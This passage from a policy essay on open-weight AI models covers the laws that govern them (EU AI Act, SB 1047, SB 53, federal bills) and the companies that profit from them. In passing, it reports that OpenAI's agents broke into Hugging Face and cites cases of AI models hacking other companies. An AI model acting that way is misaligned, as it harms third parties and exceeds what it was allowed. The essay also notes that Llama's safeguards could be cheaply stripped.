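DeepSeek put the rental cost of the chips for V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million. Few startups have that much money, although the price per operation falls as chips improve.

### The executive order of October 2023

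President Biden's order required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. They did not need permission to train or publish a model. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed more than two and a half times as much computation in training to reach that threshold.

The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. This threshold applied to a startup, EvolutionaryScale, which used about 10²⁴ operations to train the largest version of ESM3, a protein-design model it announced in June 2024. The company published only the smallest version's weights, but it had a commercial reason to keep the larger ones private, so the order may not have affected that decision.

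AI Frontiers recalled that large technology companies "cried foul" even at having to report their test results. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

### Europe's exemption and its limits

The EU AI Act partly exempts open-source models. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

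Not every open-weight model qualifies for the exemption. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use once a company passes a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence does this at 700 million users, so Llama probably doesn't qualify. DeepSeek's R1 probably does, because it has a standard open-source licence.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The developer then has to notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide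 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties will apply to more open developers as their models grow. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if it uses about 56 billion parameters per token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so if trained on the same amount of data, it would pass the threshold by using 2 per cent of them per token.

Startups that adapt somebody else's model mostly avoid the duties that fall on its developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company takes on those duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. To pass that threshold with DeepSeek-V3, a startup would have to train it on almost 5 trillion more tokens. A fine-tuning run on a billion tokens, already large for a small company, would use about one five-thousandth of that.

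Özcan and colleagues worry that the Act could subject closed models to rigorous scrutiny while similarly capable open ones come out with minimal oversight, and they want European officials to prevent this. For example, the developer of a model with an efficient design and open licence like DeepSeek-V3's would have to produce only the copyright policy and the summary. On this view, the exemption gives open developers an advantage over closed ones, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation.

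### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers could meet the Act's requirements. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that signing is voluntary and that neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines are binding. The guidelines still matter because the Commission alone enforces this part of the law.

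The Code's safety chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk. Under it, developers commit to writing down in advance which risks would be unacceptable, evaluating each model against them and sending the Commission a report. The commitment to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one that people can already download.

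OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. So did Mistral and IBM, which both publish weights. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the original list of signatories. Mistral's signature suggests that the Code was not plainly unworkable for open developers, but Mistral had other reasons to sign. It is a European company that would have to deal with the Commission anyway, and signing promised it a smoother relationship with the regulator.

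### The dispute over SB 1047

SB 1047 would have gone further than the European law by letting California sue a developer over a disaster that somebody else caused with the developer's model. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The first version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer would have had to either certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could rule out hazardous capabilities, or adopt precautions that included being able to shut the model down.

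The shutdown duty was the most serious problem for open weights. The first draft defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and its copies and derivatives. This seemed to include copies on other people's computers, which no open developer could switch off. If courts had read the draft literally, it would have been illegal to release the weights of a covered model still subject to this duty.

The other problem was that the draft did not specify when responsibility for a modified model passed to whoever modified it. Meta might have had to answer for a version of Llama that a stranger had retrained to write malware. This was a practical concern because researchers had already shown how cheaply Llama 2's safeguards could be removed.

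Lawmakers dealt with much of this over the next six months. They limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's own control, which removed the effective ban on open release. They also exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train, and dropped the perjury penalty and the planned new regulator. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, rather than give reasonable assurance that none would happen. The state could still have sued for penalties, but in most cases only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

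Under the final text, someone who modified a model also became responsible for it only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 80 per cent of the computation Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. Nearly every modification would have been far smaller, so startups that adapted open models would have been protected, and the original developers would have remained responsible for the modified versions.

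Some critics kept criticizing provisions that lawmakers had already changed. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that a compulsory "kill switch" would make people afraid to build on open models because someone might delete them. By then the shutdown duty no longer applied to copies outside the developer's control. Li also objected that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse. The amendments had reduced that problem but not removed it.

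The meaning of reasonable care for a model that anyone could modify remained in dispute. Wiener's supporters could say that reasonable care was a familiar standard and that a careful company would have a defence. A developer could run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss and publish the results. If even a version trained to be dangerous did not greatly help an attacker, the developer could show a court that it had been careful.

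Critics could reply that no court had decided such a case. A developer in 2024 would have to guess what a jury might think several years later, after a catastrophe, and the safest choice would be to keep the weights private. This objection is reasonable, but it applied to very few companies. Meta was the most obvious one that might publish a model costing more than $100 million. The main risk to startups was losing access to free models that larger companies might stop publishing.

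Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. The startups' complaint was nearly the opposite, since extending the bill to smaller models would have covered more startups. *Position* (2025), a paper that proposes its own transparency rule, says that criticism about innovation killed both SB 1047 and the Biden order. Such criticism surely contributed to both outcomes, but Newsom also objected that SB 1047 covered too few models.

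### What California and New York enacted

Newsom then asked a group of experts led by Li and two others for advice, and the group's 2025 report favoured transparency. SB 53, which he signed that September, follows this approach. Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, follow it and regularly tell the state what risks their internal use of models might pose. Companies that train such models but earn less have lighter duties, mainly to publish a short report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents.

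SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, and it does not make developers liable for harm done with someone else's modified copy of their model. It counts publishing weights as deployment, so an open developer must produce the same report as a closed one. Its security requirement covers only "unreleased" weights. An unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report every uncensored copy that appeared online.

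The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An open-weight model might have failed that test because its safeguards are easy to remove. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. It still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and it creates an oversight office.

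Illinois has since passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Three state laws mean more paperwork than one, but nearly all of it falls on the same few large companies.

California is still deciding how the law will work in practice. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will have effects well beyond its borders.

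### Delays, withheld models and costs

Meta's decision to withhold models from the EU is the clearest case of an open developer keeping a model from a market. In July 2024 the company said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then gave people and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, so European startups could not use models that their American competitors could download for free.

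But Meta's main difficulty was privacy law, which limited how it could train on Europeans' posts and photographs. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. Closed developers also delayed products in Europe. Google's Bard arrived there about four months after its American launch, and Anthropic's Claude app arrived about ten months after its own. European law as a whole has therefore delayed AI products, but these cases do not show that AI safety rules caused the delays or that open developers fared worse than closed ones.

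Meta also withheld Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its series, from everyone. Meta had said Behemoth used 288 billion parameters per token and was training on about 30 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European threshold, but the AI Act probably doesn't explain the decision, because Meta had already published Llama 3.1 405B, also above the threshold, when it knew the law was coming. AI Frontiers reported that Meta cited "novel safety concerns" for keeping its most capable models private, and Behemoth's performance had reportedly disappointed the company.

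OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in 2025 to do more safety testing, as Özcan and colleagues describe, although no law required it. Some of the delay that critics attribute to regulation would therefore happen anyway.

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, open developers have continued to publish very capable models, including Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo. This is evidence against the claim that the law has suppressed open release, though Chinese companies may not have considered Californian law at all. Public releases also don't show whether companies privately decided not to publish other models.

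Reliable figures for the cost of complying are scarce. People sometimes quote a 2021 European Commission estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. That estimate was for a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants. A company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP has different duties and a much larger budget, so the estimate doesn't apply to it.

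Legal uncertainty may burden open developers more than paperwork does. AI Frontiers calls the thresholds a "regulatory cliff" because a developer just below one has few duties, while a developer just above it may face unpredictable liability. The article lists five states, including California and New York, that had tried to codify or expand developers' liability for what others do with their models. A lawyer advising an open developer has to consider those bills even if none passes. This effect is real but hard to measure, since a company can blame legal risk for a decision it made to save money.

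Thresholds also become stricter over time if lawmakers don't update them. When European legislators agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, they could still describe it as covering only a handful of the most advanced systems. Llama 3.1 405B passed it seven months later. The Commission can change the figure, but until it does, the developer of a model far behind the frontier may have the same duties as the developer of a leading one.

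### The federal bills of late 2026

Three bills now before Congress would go further than the state laws. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each raises different problems for open release.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the frontier AI rules. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, July 2026) describes three tiers of developer, all of which train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer in these tiers would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the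 government. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to let a licensed outside organisation continuously assess their safety work.

The audits should be affordable for a company in the middle tier. It would be spending an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so if the framework, audit and staff cost $5 million a year, they would add at most 1.5 per cent to that spending. A company in the lowest tier would avoid those costs but could still face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules.

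The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses open weights in several places. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a company that had been selling access to the model would have to publish a new report before or when it posted the weights. This rule is sensible because publishing the weights changes the risk.

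The bill also applies a version of marginal risk by excluding danger from information that people can already get from somewhere "other than a foundation model". A textbook or website counts as an existing source, but another company's open-weight model does not. This prevents developers from each justifying a release by pointing to the last one. It may seem unfair to an open developer whose model would reveal only information already available from Kimi K3.

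The bill's definition of a critical safety incident has the same flaw as Anthropic's proposed rule on reporting incidents. It covers unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights even if nobody is hurt, so an open developer might have to report uncensored copies of its model within 72 hours of learning about them. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring actual harm, as the state laws do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft also left out this requirement.

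The bill also does not make clear whether a startup that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model becomes a frontier developer. It counts the computation for "the original training run" together with any later fine-tuning, so on one reading, a startup that spent a few thousand dollars adapting such a model would have to publish reports and notify officials of incidents. The earlier draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would not have applied to that startup.

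A draft statute by Dean Ball would make anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the new version. The main worry about SB 1047 was the burden on the company that published the original model. Ball's draft would relieve that company but could shift the burden to the smallest ones. The European rule and SB 1047's final text took the opposite approach. If a law spared both the original publisher and the fine-tuner, sometimes only the person who misused a modified model would be responsible for it.

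Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. If the model had already been published, the order would stop only the developer's own use and any further distribution. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which would no longer override state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a form of licensing that open-source advocates have opposed since 2023. As under Anthropic's framework, approval would probably be harder to get for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one. The effect would depend on how dangerous a model had to be for officials to refuse it.

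The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, and would require the models to meet government standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers and does not mention open weights. The bill's greatest risk to open developers is its liability provision, which, according to Hashim and colleagues, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

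That provision could clearly be used against a closed lab whose own agents break into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. It is less clear who would pay if a stranger downloaded an open-weight model, retrained it and lost control of it. If the retrained version still counted as the original developer's model, the bill would raise the same dispute as SB 1047, but without a reasonable-care standard to protect developers. If it did not, open developers would face less liability than closed ones, which run their own models and would remain liable for them.

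An older bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers open release more explicitly, because its definition of deployment includes releasing an open-source system. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, deployment would be illegal unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme and handed over its code, training data and weights on request. A company that already publishes its weights has less to lose from handing them over, but few open-weight developers disclose their training data.

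All these bills would be easier to enforce against American open developers than Chinese ones. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot could post a model without approval, and U.S. officials would struggle to collect a fine in Beijing. An American company that published weights would have to pass tests that its strongest competitors could ignore. The voluntary framework of August 2026 reportedly exempted American open-weight models, which avoided this problem (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, is now asking lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

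### Rules that would require open release

Governments could also use the law to get more open models published. *Position* would require the leading labs to release small "analog" versions of their large models for outside researchers to study. It argues that the better people understand models, the less innovation they will have to give up for safety. A small model is less useful to an attacker, but it may also lack the behaviour that most worries researchers in a large one.

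Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an antitrust safe harbour for AI labs that cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation. The leading labs want this protection from Congress because competitors that share information risk accusations of collusion. In return, any lab that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

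The schedule is meant to make American open-weight releases predictable. American companies now release weights when it suits them, so a startup cannot plan a product around the next version, and many choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Under the proposal, any cloud company could host the American models, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of computing. The labs would keep their newest models closed and continue to earn money from them.

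This would also partly test the labs' sincerity. A lab that objects to open weights only because of the danger should be willing to publish a model that independent evaluators have found safe. But a refusal would not prove bad faith, because the Manhattan Institute itself says labs withhold even older models partly for fear of distillation. Publishing the weights would make copying a model much easier, and the safe harbour is meant to help prevent that.

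Like a licensing law, the independent evaluation would require evaluators to decide how much danger is acceptable in a model that nobody can recall. If they set a strict standard, the labs would have legal protection but few models they could publish. The proposal at least gives the public a release schedule to hold the labs to, because a missed release would be easy to notice.

Small open developers might not welcome the bargain. If the law required companies such as OpenAI and Google to give away good models every few months, Mistral or Arcee AI could find it harder to raise money, because they would have to compete with free releases that the larger companies could fund from their closed business. In 2022, Altman expected OpenAI's planned open release to have the same effect on newcomers.

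## What do the defenders of open weights stand to gain?

Many of the companies that defend open weights expect to make money from them, usually by selling something that people buy more of when models are cheap. Critics can therefore accuse defenders of openness of the same thing those defenders accuse safety advocates of, which is promoting a principle that happens to suit a business. The charge fits Meta best, because it changed what it published several times as its commercial position changed. It fits university researchers and non-profits much less well.

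### Why give away an expensive model?

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheaper petrol does for cars. The programmer Joel Spolsky applied the idea to software in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*, arguing that smart companies try to make the complements of their own products as cheap as possible. Companies that sell the computers models run on gain when models cost less, and so do the many companies that build models into other products, such as a social network or an accounting program.

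In a hypothetical example, ten businesses are each considering an AI assistant for a year. Each would need $60,000 of computing from a cloud company, which spends $40,000 to supply it. A closed lab charges another $40,000 for the model, bringing the total to $100,000. Four of the businesses would pay more than that, five would pay between $60,000 and $100,000, and one would pay less than $60,000.

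| Invented example, per year | Model costs $40,000 | Model is free |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that buy an assistant | 4 | 9 |
| Cloud company's profit | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| Closed lab's income | $160,000 | $0 |

If the model were free, the lab would lose all its income and the cloud company would earn $100,000 more a year. The cloud company could therefore afford to spend up to that amount each year on developing a model and giving it away.

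This only works if rivals can't easily sell the same complement. Suppose only the cloud company offered the closed model, but two equally good competitors also run the free one. If the nine customers divide evenly, the company gets three and earns $60,000, which is less than before, and it still has to pay for training. Giving a model away is most profitable for a company whose main product is hard to replace, or that can make the model run better on its own equipment.

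The customers gain too. Four of them save $40,000 each, and five more get an assistant they could not otherwise justify buying. But the example leaves out misuse. If a criminal uses the free model to break into a hospital, the hospital pays for the damage, not the cloud company. Companies that profit from cheap models therefore have a reason to take that danger too lightly, just as closed labs have a reason to exaggerate it.

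### Meta's changes of course

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", and that publishing Llama therefore did not undercut Meta's income as it would a closed lab's. He added that this was one reason several closed labs lobbied against open source.

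He was equally open about what Meta gained. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also expected outside developers to improve the tools around Llama. Meta had published its server designs years earlier, and he said the company had saved billions of dollars once suppliers adopted them as a standard.

The essay left out one source of income. Meta took a share of the revenue that some companies earned by hosting Llama, according to a filing by authors who were suing it over copyright. The filing became public in March 2025. The sum was probably small for Meta, but it was income from access to a model.

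In July 2025, a year after the essay, Zuckerberg sounded less certain. He wrote in a note that superintelligence was "now in sight" (VentureBeat) and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published because of the risks (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). The same day, he gave investors a commercial reason for caution, wondering whether releasing very large models mainly helped competitors.

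In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, and its shares rose 6 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). On 9 July Meta began selling access to a newer version, the first time it had charged businesses to use one of its models. The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (Quartz, 2026), which Zuckerberg said was about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged.

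Meta moved back towards openness in August. It published Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg wrote an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan suggests in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

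On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, a closed model that it said had reached the frontier. Three days later it published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that "because of both safety and capabilities" the company would generally not publish its most powerful models.

*Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with Zuckerberg's remark five weeks earlier that it was quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. But the two statements may not conflict, because a company can release a model as a paid service without publishing its weights, as Meta did with Muse Wonder.

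The safety reason is believable. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a critic of Zuckerberg's essay had cited at least three cases of AI models, including Meta's own, hacking other companies. But "capabilities" is a vague word for the other reason. A company that sells access to its best model would lose customers by giving it away, and OpenAI and Anthropic had been in that position for years.

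### Chips and clouds

Nvidia makes most of the chips that run AI models, so it profits when a free model is popular, wherever people run it. In August 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that open models were bringing large enterprises, industrial companies and robotics companies into AI, CIO Dive reported. Without open models, these companies might rent a closed model instead of buying chips.

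Nvidia also builds its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that the company plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, partly to keep developers tied to its hardware. It may spend less than that on models, because the figure comes from a securities filing that describes commitments to rent cloud computing for research and for Nvidia's own cloud service.

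The work also has a technical benefit. While training Nemotron, Nvidia developed a format that stores each parameter in only four bits, and Nvidia's *Open Secret* says this is influencing the design of its future systems.

Nvidia also has a threat to defend against, because Chinese companies have been making the best open-weight models while working on replacements for its chips and software. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, mentions reports that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model entirely on Huawei's chips. If the most popular open-weight models ran best on Huawei hardware, Nvidia could lose sales far beyond China. Nvidia therefore has a reason to want strong American open models as well as permission to use Chinese ones.

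But closed models threaten Nvidia less than its campaigning suggests. OpenAI is one of its largest customers, and Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Huang shared the July letter, he wrote that the world needed both open and closed frontier models (Lichtenberg 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Nvidia would still prefer many buyers to a few, because a very large customer can bargain over prices or switch to another company's chips. Anthropic already trains models on chips designed by Google and Amazon.

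Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, closely matches the example of the invented cloud company. Amazon (2026) said that open weights gave customers control over their AI. Anyone can download Ergo, but Amazon also sells access to it through Bedrock, its service for running models. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that a faster mode using Amazon's newest chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, against just over 400 in the standard service. A rival cloud company can offer Ergo but not those chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily customers could run the model on their own infrastructure at first. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, describes the model and the chip system as a single bet on cheaper AI.

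Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it has interests on both sides. Ergo scored 65.4 per cent on Amazon's own test of realistic tasks, against 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Amazon can earn something whether customers choose Ergo for easy work or Opus for hard work.

### Who signed the July letter

Microsoft shepherded the July 2026 letter defending open weights, according to Willison. Microsoft eventually listed more than 270 signatories, and most of them had some commercial reason to want cheap models.

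| Type of signatory | Examples | What they gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | More customers who buy hardware |
| Cloud and hosting | Microsoft, Amazon, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Fees for running models they did not have to train |
| Software and apps | Replit, Notion, Zoom, Uber | Lower costs and more choice of supplier |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Startups that spend less on models |
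| Open-weight developers | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | Freedom to keep publishing |
| Non-profits | Mozilla, EleutherAI, the Linux Foundation | No model sales, though some rely on corporate money |

James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, wrote that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but this was doubtful even then. Meta had started charging for Muse Spark 1.1 two weeks earlier, and Zuckerberg had described some of its abilities as "state-of-the-art or very close to it". Microsoft sold OpenAI's models and owned a large stake in the company.

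These mixed interests make the letter more informative. Microsoft would gain from higher prices for OpenAI's models and also from hosting free ones, so its support for open weights is a little more informative than Nvidia's. It still reveals little, because Microsoft could reasonably expect to earn more from hosting.

### Investors, Mistral and Chinese labs

Andreessen Horowitz, which accused the closed labs of using safety to suppress open source, led an investment in Mistral in December 2023. It also backs many startups that pay for models and would keep more of their revenue if prices fell. But the firm has invested in OpenAI too, so rules that destroyed open competitors would have helped one of its investments while harming many others. The firm does have a financial interest, but it is harder to calculate than its critics or its own op-ed implied.

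Mistral had a different reason to publish its weights. It was a few months old and almost unknown outside the industry when it released its first model in September 2023, and free weights were a cheap way to win attention and recruits. It could then sell stronger models, support and custom work. It also appeals to European governments and companies that want a supplier outside America.

Open weights let Chinese labs reach foreign users who don't trust Chinese servers. A German manufacturer that won't send its designs to Beijing can run Qwen on its own servers or pay a European company to host it. Those users then run the models on other companies' chips, which helps labs that can't buy enough advanced chips themselves. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described open source as more a matter of culture than business and said it earned respect and attracted talent. Sutskever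 had noticed the same recruiting advantage in 2016.

Alibaba sells cloud computing, so cheap models help it the same way they help Amazon. According to Constantin, Alibaba's chairman told an audience in Turin in October 2026 that open source was Europe's only route to independence. But Alibaba had kept the weights of its best model, Qwen3-Max, private in 2025, so Europeans who wanted that model had to depend on Alibaba.

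The Chinese government has its own interest in foreign adoption. In a speech at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and presented China as the champion of openness. Lichtenberg pointed out that this put Xi's position close to that of Huang, who had called Chinese open models "excellent".

### Lobbying and election money

The clearest early case of lobbying by an open-weight company is Mistral's campaign over the EU AI Act. In 2023 it argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, warned that the law could kill the company. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The final law kept binding duties but gave open models a partial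 exemption.

On 26 February 2024, less than three months after negotiators agreed on the law, Mistral launched its best model yet, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. The same day, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, complained that the campaign for a European champion now looked like a front for American technology companies. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that commercial models would pay for the company's research and that it would keep publishing open ones, which it did.

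Mensch's defence is fair but incomplete. Mistral had opposed rules for all models, including closed ones, and it had no obligation to give its best work away. But politicians who thought they were protecting an open alternative to the American giants were also protecting a company about to sell a closed model through one of them. Mistral had a strong reason to emphasise its role as an open alternative.

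In California, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator led much of the opposition to SB 1047. Y Combinator circulated a letter among founders warning that developers could go to jail, based on the perjury provision in the bill's early versions. California could have prosecuted someone who knowingly lied, but an honest mistake about a model's abilities isn't perjury, so supporters of the bill had good reason to call the warning misleading.

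Some of the bill's academic critics also had financial interests. Fei-Fei Li had founded World Labs, a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and Andrew Ng ran an investment fund. Readers of Li's article against the bill would have benefited from knowing about the investment, though neither critic's interests show that they were wrong.

By 2025 the same investors were preparing to spend far more on elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee, launched that August with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investor Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. The committee wanted a single national framework in place of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its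 own political committees and promised them tens of millions of dollars.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations are not proof of OpenAI's policy. Still, the donations fit poorly with Andreessen Horowitz's theory that closed labs want regulation in order to suppress open source, because the firm and the president of the best-known closed lab were funding the same campaign against regulation. A simpler explanation is that both expected to do better with fewer rules. Companies took sides in the election spending according to how much regulation they wanted, and openness had little to do with it.

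### What the word "open" can hide

Some academics object to openness as a business strategy without wanting models kept secret. David Gray Widder of Cornell, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging company Signal, made this case in a 2023 paper, *Open (For Business)*, and in *Nature* the following year. They accept that open AI can make systems easier to inspect, reuse and adapt, but deny that openness alone does much to spread power, because a few companies still control the computing power, the data and the money for skilled labour that large models require.

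Their best example is software for building models. Meta created PyTorch, which most AI researchers now use, and made it free. Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that this had been valuable because outside developers were using the same tools as Meta, so Meta could easily adopt their inventions. Thousands of people therefore improved Meta's tools without Meta paying them. These developers benefited too, or they would not have used PyTorch, but Meta had the platforms and data to profit most.

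Widder and his colleagues also argue that some companies use the word "open" to win lighter regulation, while others warn about open models to win rules that favour them. On this view, Meta and the closed labs are both trying to shape regulation to their own advantage.

The argument is persuasive about who can train a leading model, but less so about who can use one. A university can run an open-weight model without Meta's data centres, and Meta cannot raise the price or cut off access. The rise of DeepSeek and Moonshot also showed that open research could help companies other than the American giants compete, although both still needed a lot of money and computing power.

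In a 2024 study, *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University scored more than 40 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, code, documentation and licensing. Many of the systems came from makers who called them open source but had published little beyond the weights. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worried that the EU AI Act's open-source exemption would reward companies for claiming openness while revealing almost nothing about their data.

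A company can publish a model's weights and still restrict its competitors, as Meta did with Llama. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 required the largest technology companies to get permission to use the models, and forbade everyone to use the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. The second rule resembles the terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic object to distillation. Meta relaxed it in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, but required developers who trained a new model on Llama's outputs and distributed it to put "Llama" at the start of its name.

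The licence for Muse Spark Open is restrictive as well. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, sets out what they are:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- Companies that deploy it and earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate licence.
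- Users must accept Meta's rules on what the model may do.
- The terms extend to modified versions and to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether others can safely train on them.

Lambert says other open-weight developers also restrict large companies in order to demand a share of hosting revenue. He expects that many users will ignore the terms and that Meta will pursue only the worst violations.

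Constantin thinks Meta's policy of opening weaker models and closing the best one fits the EU exemption well. But Llama probably doesn't qualify because its licence restricts the largest companies, and a licence with a revenue limit would probably disqualify a model for the same reason. If so, Meta gets good publicity from the word "open" in Muse Spark Open but not the exemption.

### Defenders with less to gain

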